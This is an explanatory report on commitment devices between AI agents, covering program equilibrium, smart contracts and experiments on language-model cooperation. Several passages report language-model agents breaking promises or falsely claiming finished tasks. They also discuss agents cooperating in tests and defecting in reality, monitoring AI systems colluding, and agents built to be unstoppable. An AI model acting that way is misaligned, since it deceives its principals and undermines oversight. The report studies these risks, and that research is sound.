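# Commitment devices between AI agents and unintended escalation

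## What is a commitment device, and how can an AI agent have one?

A commitment device is anything that prevents an agent from departing from a course of action it has announced, or penalizes it for doing so. Deposits and signed contracts are examples. AI agents, programs that plan and act on someone's behalf with little supervision, can have commitment devices too, including some that no human negotiator ever had. Researchers who study cooperation between AI systems mostly welcome this, because agents that can bind themselves can reach deals that would be impossible on trust alone. But a device triggered by a false alarm may set off the other side's automatic response, and this may lead to a conflict that nobody behind the agents wanted.

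Suppose a retailer and its supplier each use a purchasing agent to deal with the other. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, defines such an agent as software that holds payment credentials and makes transactions without a person approving each one. The supplier's agent has a rule to stop deliveries and keep the retailer's deposit if a payment is late. The retailer's agent has a rule to cancel every standing order and claim the supplier's deposit if deliveries stop. The retailer pays at 23:40 on the due date, but the supplier's server keeps its log in another time zone and records the payment under the next day's date. The supplier's agent stops deliveries, the retailer's agent then cancels the orders, and by morning the firms have lost a year's business even though the payment was on time.

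Each firm here is a principal, the party on whose behalf an agent acts. The wrong date is an incident, a small harmful event that no principal meant as an attack. It was the trigger for the supplier's rule, and a trigger works the same way whether or not the observation behind it is correct. The retailer's agent made no mistake, because the trucks really had stopped.

### Commitments, threats and promises

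*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or would leave the actor significantly worse off. A commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. If nobody else knows about a commitment device, it can bind the actor without making the commitment credible. Others may also believe a bluff, even though nothing binds the actor to carry it out.

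A commitment is a promise when it benefits the other side and a threat when it harms them. Many commitments are both. For example, a seller who commits to deliver if and only if the customer pays is promising to deliver in return for payment and threatening to withhold delivery otherwise.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) draws the distinctions that most later work uses. A "soft" device attaches a penalty to breaking a commitment, while a "hard" device removes the other options, as invaders do when they burn their own boats. An agent can set up a unilateral device alone, but a multilateral one, such as a legal contract, takes effect only when several parties consent. An unconditional commitment fixes an action whatever happens, and a conditional commitment fixes it only if a stated condition holds. Both rules in the purchasing case are conditional, and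 if each firm wrote its own, both are unilateral. Dafoe and colleagues consider unilateral conditional commitments hard to construct, probably because they tie an agent to a complicated pattern of behaviour, though a program may need only a few lines of code to specify such a pattern.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adopts a format from earlier work on software agents: a debtor owes a creditor an action once a condition holds, within a time window, unless something releases the debtor. When the commitment is a threat, the "creditor" is the target. Writing the supplier's rule in this format shows that it has a condition and an action but no release, so the stoppage continues even after somebody finds the time-zone error.

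### Two games

Two small games show what commitments can buy. In both tables the first number is agent A's payoff, the second is agent B's, and higher is better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each agent can cooperate or defect:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, agent A gets more by defecting whatever agent B does: 5 rather than 3 if B cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if B defects. B is in the same position, so both defect and get 1, though both would prefer 3. Better information or more talk wouldn't change this, but a conditional commitment would, as Dafoe and colleagues point out. If A binds itself to cooperate if and only if B cooperates, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. If A instead commits unconditionally to cooperating, B defects and gets 5, while A gets 0.

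B may cooperate even if it isn't certain that A's commitment is real. Suppose B assigns probability *q* to the commitment being real and expects A to defect otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* to B and defecting is worth 1, so B cooperates if *q* exceeds one third.

Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
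| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In this game, a player can gain from an unconditional commitment. If A locks its steering wheel and B sees this, B swerves because −1 is better than −10, and A gets 1. The threat can work even if B thinks A will probably swerve. If B puts the chance that A goes straight at *p*, swerving gives B −*p* on average and going straight gives 1 − 11*p*, so B should swerve if *p* is above 10%. But B can lock its wheel as well, and then both get −10. The advantage of locking first drives commitment races, in which each side commits before it has thought or learned enough.

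### How to bind software

One way for A to make a commitment is to let B read its code. If B can inspect A's program and be sure that A will run that program and no other, the program is the commitment. Program equilibrium is the theory of what agents can achieve when they can read each other's programs. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that this kind of transparency had yet to find practical applications. Firms also have reasons to keep their agents' code private. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect such firms to rely on an intermediary to vouch for the code, and point out that the intermediary could be bribed to vouch falsely.

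Smart contracts are already in use. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of independent computers keep synchronized. Nobody, including its author, can change the program after it is deployed. In an example from *The Agent Economy* (2026), one agent pays into a contract to have a computation done. The agent doing the work submits a cryptographic proof of completion, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money, so neither agent has to trust the other.

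The same mechanism also works for threats. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) shows that a contract can make an otherwise empty threat credible by committing a player to act irrationally in particular situations. For example, a supplier might never choose to ruin a good customer over one late payment, but if a contract takes the customer's deposit automatically, the customer knows the supplier no longer has that choice.

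*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) models how commitments can support cooperation. Each player submits a reaction function, a rule that sets their action for each action of the others, and backs it with a deposit. In a game with two players and two actions, there are four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two "match" rules support mutual cooperation, and neither player can gain by switching to another rule. Mutual defection is also consistent with both rules, but the model favors cooperation because it assumes each player judges a pair of rules by the consistent outcome that player likes best. The model also assumes that each rule responds to the other player's real action, whereas a deployed contract responds to a record of that action, which may contain a time-zone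 error.

Sun and colleagues emphasize this weakness, listing as an open problem whether the inputs to a commitment reflect the true state of the world. They report that in 2023 blockchain commitments already coordinated trading programs with between several million and billions of dollars at stake, and they cite a $20 million loss from an exploit of lopsided payoffs in such commitments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) states that smart contracts are inapplicable where there is no reliable digital source for the facts in an agreement, such as the physical condition of a building. A smart contract also binds only the money it holds, while the agent can keep adapting its plans. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) warns against treating the contract and the agent as the same kind of computation.

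A platform can bind the agent's actions more directly. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) describe a system in which an agent works inside a sandbox, the Airlock, and can reach the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Each time the agent uses a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the step respects the contract. A small program checks the proof and allows the step only if the proof is valid. In their example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that has no qualifying rating, and the booking fails whatever the agent's motive. They prove that the contract's constraints hold for any agent, even a hostile one, as long as the Airlock works and the tool descriptions are accurate.

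This is probably the strongest way available to bind an agent's conduct. It suits promises of restraint, since the clauses state what must stay true at every moment (spend at most 2,000 euros, show the passport only to the consulate). It is less obvious how to use it to force an agent to retaliate. Ciliberto and colleagues develop it for one agent under one contract, so their results don't cover two agents with pledges against each other. They also concede that enforcement cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms.

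The most drastic option is to hand the decision to an agent that no one can override. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an agent that uses secure hardware to generate and seal its own cryptographic keys, so that even the person who deployed it cannot extract them or sign in its place. The agent pays for its own computing from its own wallet. Spore.fun, a project that launched in 2024, runs language-model agents in roughly this way. Such software can be very hard to stop. In 2016, Ethereum's operators had to split the whole network to halt a single rogue contract, The DAO.

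Most AI agents are far from having a reliable commitment device. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes the common claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since administrators can still shut down the servers it runs on. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes a similar problem with commitments trained into a model, because the user can switch the agent off. An off switch reassures the principal who controls it, but it also gives everyone else a reason to doubt the agent's commitment.

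### Habits and announcements bind nothing

Language-model agents readily announce their intentions, but these announcements are weak evidence of what they will do. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues assigned nine models a public promise in six simple games, then let each model choose its action in private. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios. Because the researchers assigned the promises, this result may not show how models treat promises of their own. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues therefore had agents write their own announcements over ten rounds of play. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in another. Newer models have replaced these, but the same model's rate varied between games, which suggests that a general "honesty" score would not reliably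 predict whether a model will do what it announces.

Sometimes an agent has no means of keeping its word. Tang and colleagues tested requests such as "remind me tomorrow" on assistants that could not run again before the user's next message. Four small open models either promised to do the task or falsely claimed to have done it in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for a frontier model. Similarly, an agent without access to the delivery system cannot carry out a threat to freeze deliveries.

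An agent trained to retaliate may well do so, unlike one that makes an empty announcement, but its habit is still not a commitment. Nothing stops the agent from relenting when a corrected log arrives or when its principal tells it to, and the other side has no guarantee that it will retaliate in the first place. To an outside observer, a single episode of retaliation may look the same whether it comes from a habit or a commitment. An experiment in which language models retaliate therefore shows only an inclination, and learning what a commitment device adds would require comparing models with and without one. Some agents also escalate on purpose because it serves their goals, and removing every commitment device might change very little for them.

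### Dual use, and what "unintended" means

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it lets agents secure deals that mistrust would otherwise prevent, but also lets them extort. Ransomware, in their example, is more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. They also warn that commitments can be dangerous without a bad actor. A commitment may rest on a mistake, and it may be credible only to the extent that no human can step in to correct it, as with Dead Hand, the Soviet system for guaranteeing a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated. In a network of agents, a few triggered commitments could set off a cascade.

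The claim is logically hard to dispute, since the commitment that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma already contains a threat to defect. Even so, Dafoe and colleagues guess that broad gains in cooperative ability do more good than harm, partly because two well-armed sides deter each other, so gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out. That argument seems weakest for accidents, because deterrence works on someone who is deciding whether to attack, and in the purchasing case nobody was making such a decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends binding commitment devices for agents, but also human approval before irreversible transactions and cancellation periods for high-value ones.

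In this report, a conflict is unintended if it began with an incident and no principal would have chosen the outcome. Successful extortion does not qualify, because the extortionist wanted the outcome. The supplier's stoppage does qualify, even though the supplier chose the rule, because the supplier wanted prompt payment and would have paid a good deal to avoid what happened that morning.

To find out whether commitments made such a conflict worse, we have to compare the same incident with and without them. The agents, the misdated payment and everything before it stay the same, but in the version without commitments the agents choose freely. If the principals lose more with the commitments in force, the commitments amplified the incident. If the free agents damage the relationship just as much, their habits are the cause. The test covers one incident at a time, so commitments that made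 an incident worse can still be worth having if they prevent enough deliberate attacks or make enough trade possible.

How badly commitments can fail depends on the actions they trigger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual retaliation lowers each agent's payoff from 3 to 1, which is what it would get without commitments. In Chicken, mutual retaliation lowers each agent's payoff to −10.

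## Can agents that read each other's code bind themselves to cooperate?

In theory they can. Two agents that read each other's programs before acting can both cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they will never meet again and have no court or deposit to enforce cooperation. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) proved this with a one-line program. But that program defects against an honest partner whose code differs from its own by even a single space, and much of the later work looks for programs that avoid this problem.

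### Programs in place of moves

Tennenholtz turns an ordinary game into a program game by having each player submit a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the others and outputs an action, and the players get the original game's payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs, one for each player, from which no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

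Programs can read each other's text, so a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is textually identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Suppose two firms face the Prisoner's Dilemma from before, where each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), which tests language models as writers of such programs, uses the same payoffs. If both firms submit the exact-copy program, the texts match and each firm gets 3. If one firm switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the other firm's program defects and the firm that switched gets 1 at best. Neither firm gains by switching. In the original game, defecting was better whatever the other firm did, but here a firm that switches to a defecting program makes the other firm's program defect too.

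R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each published this program in the 1980s (Oesterheld, 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*). Tennenholtz's larger contribution is a theorem about every finite game, with any number of players. The theorem uses a player's threat point, which is the most that player can get when all the others choose their strategies to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because the worst B can do to A is defect, and A's best reply is to defect as well. In Chicken it is −1, because the worst B can do is go straight, and A's best reply is to swerve.

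Under the theorem, a set of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if the players can reach it with some combination of strategies, possibly random ones, and every player gets at least its threat point. This is a folk theorem, but the familiar folk theorems are about repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds, and this game has only one round.

Tennenholtz proves this with a single program that every player submits. The program contains each player's part of an agreed plan and, for each player, the strategies the others would use to hold that player to its threat point. It compares its own text with all the others. If they match, it plays its part of the plan. If one player's text is different, the other programs punish that player, who then gets no more than the threat point. That is no better than the agreed plan, so nobody has a reason to deviate. An equilibrium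 of the Prisoner's Dilemma also can't give a player less than 1, since a program that always defects earns at least 1 against any other program.

### One extra space

The proof considers one player who switches programs while the others keep theirs, so it doesn't cover two players who both want to cooperate but write the program slightly differently. In *49*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that one extra space is enough to break the scheme. So is writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Two firms could even agree on the program by email and still fail to cooperate if one firm's server changed the line endings when it saved the file.

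*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A player can add a list of other texts its program will accept, but this only helps with programs somebody thought of in advance.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two mismatched programs both defect and get 1 each. The commitment has failed to help, but it has made things worse only if the agents would otherwise have cooperated out of habit.

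In Chicken, however, Tennenholtz's construction gives a program that swerves if the two programs' texts match and goes straight if they don't, because going straight limits the other driver to at most −1. Two exact copies both swerve and get 0. If one copy has an extra space, both go straight and get −10. The calculation of the threat point assumed that the punished driver would swerve, but here that driver's program is also punishing. Without commitments, the game has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight one time in ten and loses only 0.1 on average, which is slightly worse than the result with matching programs but far better than the result with the extra space.

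### Cooperating on proof

A player cares how the other program behaves, and the exact text of its code is a poor guide to that. Barasz and colleagues therefore study FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Extra spaces in the opponent's code make no difference to such a proof. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its axioms (those of ordinary arithmetic) don't prove falsehoods.

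FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is much less obvious. If two programs each tried to predict the other by running it, A would run B, which would run A, and so on forever. Proof looks just as circular, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Barasz and colleagues resolve this circularity with Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It states that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P.

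Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then each FairBot, if it searches long enough, finds a proof that the other one cooperates.
2. A FairBot that finds such a proof cooperates. So both cooperate, and P is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the programs' definitions, so the proof system can reproduce them. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
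4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

A real program can't search for a proof forever. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to some maximum length, provided both limits are high enough. The two limits don't have to be equal.

It matters whether a program searches for a proof of cooperation or a proof of defection. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, at least when the proof limit is high enough for FairBots to cooperate. This happens even though the program sounds more forgiving than FairBot. The reason is a symmetry that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their programs contain no information about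 payoffs, so "cooperate" and "defect" are just two labels, and swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns FairBot's proof of mutual cooperation into a proof of mutual defection for the forgiving program. When the forgiving program meets FairBot, it cooperates while FairBot defects. Duclaux and colleagues settled this last case, previously an open problem, and checked their proofs by computer.

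This seems to me the most worrying result in the theory, because simple tests wouldn't reveal the fault.

FairBot and the forgiving program both cooperate with a program that always cooperates and defect against one that always defects. They behave differently only against programs that reason about them.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate no matter what it did, even though it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it defects against a program that always cooperates.

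All of this requires programs that other programs can prove things about. A short script may qualify, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything useful about the output of a large neural network may be impossible.

### Cooperating by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returns to the naive idea of running the opponent and repairs the endless loop with a biased coin. The program has two steps:

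1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy the result.

It is called the ε-grounded FairBot, or "grounded bot" for short. Oesterheld compares it to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, except that the earlier moves are simulated.

When two grounded bots meet, A usually runs B, which usually runs A, but at every level the chain stops with probability ε. The probability that it continues past *n* levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Counting the real program as the first level, the average depth is 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the average is ten levels, nine of them simulated. The last level cooperates and each level above copies the one below it, so both bots always cooperate.

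An opponent that always defects gains a little from the coin. With probability ε the bot cooperates and the defector gets 5, and otherwise the bot defects and the defector gets 1. The defector's average is 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, or 1.4 if ε is 0.1. Cooperating would have earned 3, so always defecting is worse as long as ε is below one half.

That bound is too generous, because an opponent may defect only some of the time. Suppose it defects with probability *d*. The bot's simulation is a separate draw from the opponent's real choice, so the bot defects with probability (1 − ε)*d*. Working through the four outcomes gives the opponent an average payoff of

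3 + (2 − 3(1 − ε))*d* − (1 − ε)*d*².

When *d* is very small, the last term is negligible. The opponent gains 2 for each unit of probability it moves to defection (5 instead of 3), but loses 3(1 − ε) because the bot cooperates less often. Occasional defection is therefore unprofitable only if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε can be at most one third. At ε = 0.4, for example, constant defection earns only 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 earned by always cooperating.

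Oesterheld's 2022 note gives a limit of two thirds for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. The same calculation with a 4 also gives two thirds, so the two results are consistent. A designer who copied the limit from one game to another would choose a bot that other agents would gain by exploiting.

The note also asks whether people who pick different repairs can still cooperate. Oesterheld proves that FairBot, PrudentBot and the grounded bot all cooperate with one another, with a condition on PrudentBot. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of them. Here is how each program fares against a reworded version of itself and against two very simple opponents:

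| Program | Reworded version of itself | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy | both defect | defects | defects |
| FairBot | both cooperate | defects | cooperates |
| Cooperate unless proof of defection | both defect | defects | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | both cooperate | defects | defects |
| Grounded bot | both cooperate | defects with probability 1 − ε | cooperates |

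The condition on PrudentBot is needed because the grounded bot's coin sometimes makes it cooperate regardless of what its opponent does. With ε = 0.1, the grounded bot defects against an unconditional defector only 90% of the time. Oesterheld's PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent defects against such a defector with at least a threshold probability. If the threshold is 90% or a little under, the two bots cooperate. If it is 95%, PrudentBot treats the grounded bot as exploitable and defects, and the grounded bot copies the defection 90% of the time. Neither designer wanted this outcome, even though both programs work as specified.

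### Three or more agents

With three players, the grounded bot has two opponents. If it simulates both, each simulation can start two more, and the simulations multiply faster than the coin flips end them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate that for ε below one half, the chance that the process ever stops is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine when ε = 0.1.

Simulating one opponent at random works in some games, but not when the bot needs to know who defected first. If A's simulation shows B defecting, B may be an aggressor, or B may be punishing C for an earlier defection.

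Their solution is a shared list of random numbers that every program can read. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.07. A program counts two entries before the first one below 0.1, so it treats the current round as round three of an imaginary repeated game. To compute the moves in round two, it runs all the programs with the first entry removed. To compute the moves in round one, it removes the first two entries, and the programs then act immediately because 0.07 is at the front. Every branch stops at the same entry, so the program can identify who defected first and respond as it would in a real repeated game.

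With this list, Cooper and colleagues recover essentially the whole folk theorem for any number of players: simulation can support any reachable payoffs that give everyone strictly more than their threat point. This takes more coordination, because the match with a repeated game holds only if the players use the same list and the same ε, although the programs still stop if the values of ε differ. In these equilibria, programs also punish each other for consulting a private source of random numbers, since a player could use one to hide a deviation. As constructed, this rule could lead to punishment even when a program uses the numbers to choose a password. Filan objected in the interview that a player might reasonably regard private randomness as its own business. Oesterheld agreed that this was fair and suggested that such punishment may be unnecessary where the randomness does no harm.

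Without the shared list, the folk theorem fails. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The other two can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, who enforces a split of 9 each. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability three quarters, and each of the others hires a lawyer when its own simulation shows a defection. Their simulations use separate random numbers, so they both hire a lawyer only nine times in sixteen. Pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average, more than the 10 it would get if all cooperated. The others can't deter it by defecting in response either.

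Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no set of programs that learn about one another only by running each other can keep all three pirates cooperating. The proof assumes a mild condition that rules out programs that punish by refusing to halt. But when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, a punisher's effect doesn't depend on whether others join in, and simulation with private randomness again supports every outcome above the threat points.

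Private simulations can also produce conflicts that no agent simulated. In Oesterheld's example from the interview, one agent simulates a world where Alice has defected and everyone is punishing her, so it joins in. A second agent simulates a world where all is well, so it cooperates. The first agent therefore attacks alone, because the coalition it thought it was joining doesn't exist.

### Stable does not mean peaceful or fair

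When agents can read each other's code, the folk theorem allows mutual cooperation, but it also allows many other outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every stable outcome of the original game in which the players don't randomize remains stable in the program game, so two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

Threats can also sustain very unequal deals. In an example from Filan's interview, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second's program defects permanently against anyone who submits a different program, and 1.8 is better than the 1 from mutual defection. The second player could cooperate as little as one time in three, which would give the first exactly 1 and the second about 4.3.

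An equilibrium like this is peaceful as long as both sides have accepted the same deal. Suppose instead that each firm submits a program demanding the 3.8 for itself. The programs don't match, so both punish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each firm gets 1, while in Chicken two drivers who both demand the right of way get −10 each. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the two programs aren't in equilibrium. It shows which deals would be stable once everyone had settled on them, but it doesn't model the bargaining needed to get there. Later designs let programs renegotiate before they punish.

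If one program cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, the other could ignore the difference, defect slightly more often, or defect for good. Oesterheld told Filan that the proportionate response is unclear and probably depends on the game. The literature also has no formal definition of the "robustness" that its newer programs are designed to achieve. A definition would have to separate harmless differences from real attacks, and a commitment must make the same distinction to avoid escalation.

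### Reading and running the code correctly

Except for Duclaux and colleagues' more general model, every result so far assumes that each program receives the other's true and complete code, which firms may prefer to keep private. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that get only partial information about their opponents. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes a different action, no program can reward or punish what the other really does. The outcomes that are stable without randomization are then the same as if no program had read the other's code, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

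Partial access to code can still help agents cooperate if it reveals something about behaviour. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency allowed equilibria to support more cooperation, and more cooperation also emerged when successful programs spread through a population. They see this as partly dangerous, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might use transparency to collude.

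Testing another agent is a form of partial access, but a program that can distinguish a test from the real interaction can cooperate in the test and then defect. The grounded bot avoids this problem in theory because its opponent receives the same input in a simulation as in reality. An AI agent with a clock, a bank balance or a live internet connection would have plenty of clues about whether it was being tested.

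The models also assume that programs run as written. Tennenholtz requires every program to halt, and he gives a player who submits a faulty program a very low payoff and all the other players a very high one. He needs this rule only to keep faulty programs out of the equilibrium, but in the conflicts this report considers, a bug on one side can hurt both.

Execution errors are a particular problem for the grounded bot because it copies the result of its simulation, so an error deep in the chain can reach the real decision. Suppose a program has a 1% chance of outputting the wrong action at every level. With ε = 0.1, two grounded bots that should always cooperate would each defect about 8.5% of the time. Raising ε to one third shortens the chain and cuts this to about 2.9%, but leaves no margin against an opponent that defects on purpose.

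## Do language-model agents cooperate more when their agreements bind them?

Language-model agents usually cooperate more when their agreements bind them. In two experiments, agents played the same games with and without enforceable contracts. They earned more on average when they could bind each other, though contracts written in ordinary language brought no overall gain. Very little could go wrong by accident in either experiment, so both are much better evidence about cooperation than about escalation.

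Agents that only announce their plans may lie, and they may also disagree about whether an announcement is binding. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues found that some models treat announcements as binding and others don't. When different models played together, this difference produced payoff gaps in the first round that lasted through all ten. An enforced contract avoids this problem because it works the same way however each model interprets a promise.

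### Contracts compared with other incentives

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. They used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and four games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, one of them the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models played almost every possible match-up three times, making over 50,000 decisions, under instructions to maximize their own points. With no help, the newer models nearly always defected. The researchers then added one of these mechanisms:

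- **Repetition:** the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. In a fuller version they also see the records of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediation:** an agent can hand its move to a mediator, whose publicly known plan depends on who else has done so.
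- **Contract:** the agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

Only the last two involve binding. In the table, 0 is what agents earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after 1,000 simulated steps in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
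|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population, but after selection, repetition did almost as well without binding anyone. Binding seems to matter most when an agent can't choose its partners and some of them reciprocate poorly.

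Each agent proposed a contract, all of them voted, and the players then decided whether to accept the winning contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81% of the proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. The gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had an average payoff of 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues attribute the gap to Claude sometimes being "overly nice".

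A contract also adds less when the agents would cooperate without one. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 realistic high-stakes scenarios, such as a defence minister deciding whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. In the scenarios built on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 75% of the time without a contract. In *CoopEval*'s abstract games, the same model almost always defected. The wording of the task probably explains much of the difference.

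Cobben and colleagues also included 379 scenarios based on Chicken. Across all models, 77% of choices in these scenarios were socially best, compared with 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They tested five ways to improve outcomes, including commitment devices. Mediation worked best, and the gains reached 31%.

### Why both sides have to sign

Tewolde and colleagues required consent for the contracts in *CoopEval*, citing a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie. It showed that players won't achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each unilaterally makes a binding promise to pay the other.

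This is surprising, because one-sided promises seem like they should work. In the earlier game, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each agent promises to pay the other 2.1 for cooperating. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating, because the two payments cancel, and 2.9 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 2.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better either way, so both cooperate.

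But A can do better by submitting a different promise while B's stays in force. A promises to pay B 10 if A itself cooperates, and 1.1 if A defects and B cooperates. The first part commits A to defecting, since it would now lose too much by cooperating. B can see that A will defect, so it cooperates, which gets it 1.1 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. A ends up with 3.9 and B with 1.1. B could have done the same to A, so the original pair of promises isn't stable.

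If a contract needs both signatures, A can't rewrite its half while holding B to the other half, because B's obligations lapse unless the two agree on the same text. Suppose the contract requires an agent who defects alone to pay the other 3. A then gets 3 by cooperating, whatever B does. By defecting, A gets 2 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects. Both agents therefore cooperate.

Consent doesn't make the terms fair, since B might accept a contract that gives it 1.1 if the alternative is 1. But B can at least compare the contract with having none, which the target of a unilateral threat can't do. In the purchasing case, neither firm asked the other to approve its rule for stopping deliveries or cancelling orders. If they had, somebody might have noticed that the two rules would trigger each other.

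These contracts also do less damage than retaliation when triggered by mistake, because they only move points from one agent to another. Suppose both agents cooperate but a faulty record shows A defecting. The contract transfers 3 points from A to B, leaving A with 0 and B with 6. A is worse off, but the total is still 6, and B could return the points. If the faulty record had instead triggered mutual retaliation, each agent would have got 1 point, and the other 4 would have been lost for good.

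### Contracts in code and in ordinary language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested enforcement in a more complicated game. Two agents cross a four-by-four board of coloured tiles, and each step uses up a chip of the tile's colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and two green, the other with 14 blue and two green. An agent gets 20 points for reaching the far corner plus 5 for every chip it has left, or nothing if it doesn't get there. On 20 of the 80 boards neither agent can finish without the other's chips, on 40 only one of them can, and on the remaining 20 both can.

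In the basic version, the agents can promise to pay for each other's later steps but can refuse when the time comes. The six models, each playing against a copy of itself, broke 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a model turned the agreed terms into a short structured list of tiles and chips, both agents confirmed it, and software carried out the transfers. In another, the contract was the negotiation transcript, and a judge model read it before every move to decide whether it covered the move. Each model played each board once under each condition, except GPT-4.1, which played each board five times.

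With the code contract, the agents' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum, and both agents finished in 79% of games, compared with 60% without a contract. With the ordinary-language contract, the joint score was 75% and both agents finished in 57% of games. The ordinary-language contract did worst on the boards where each agent needed the other. Both agents finished in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract.

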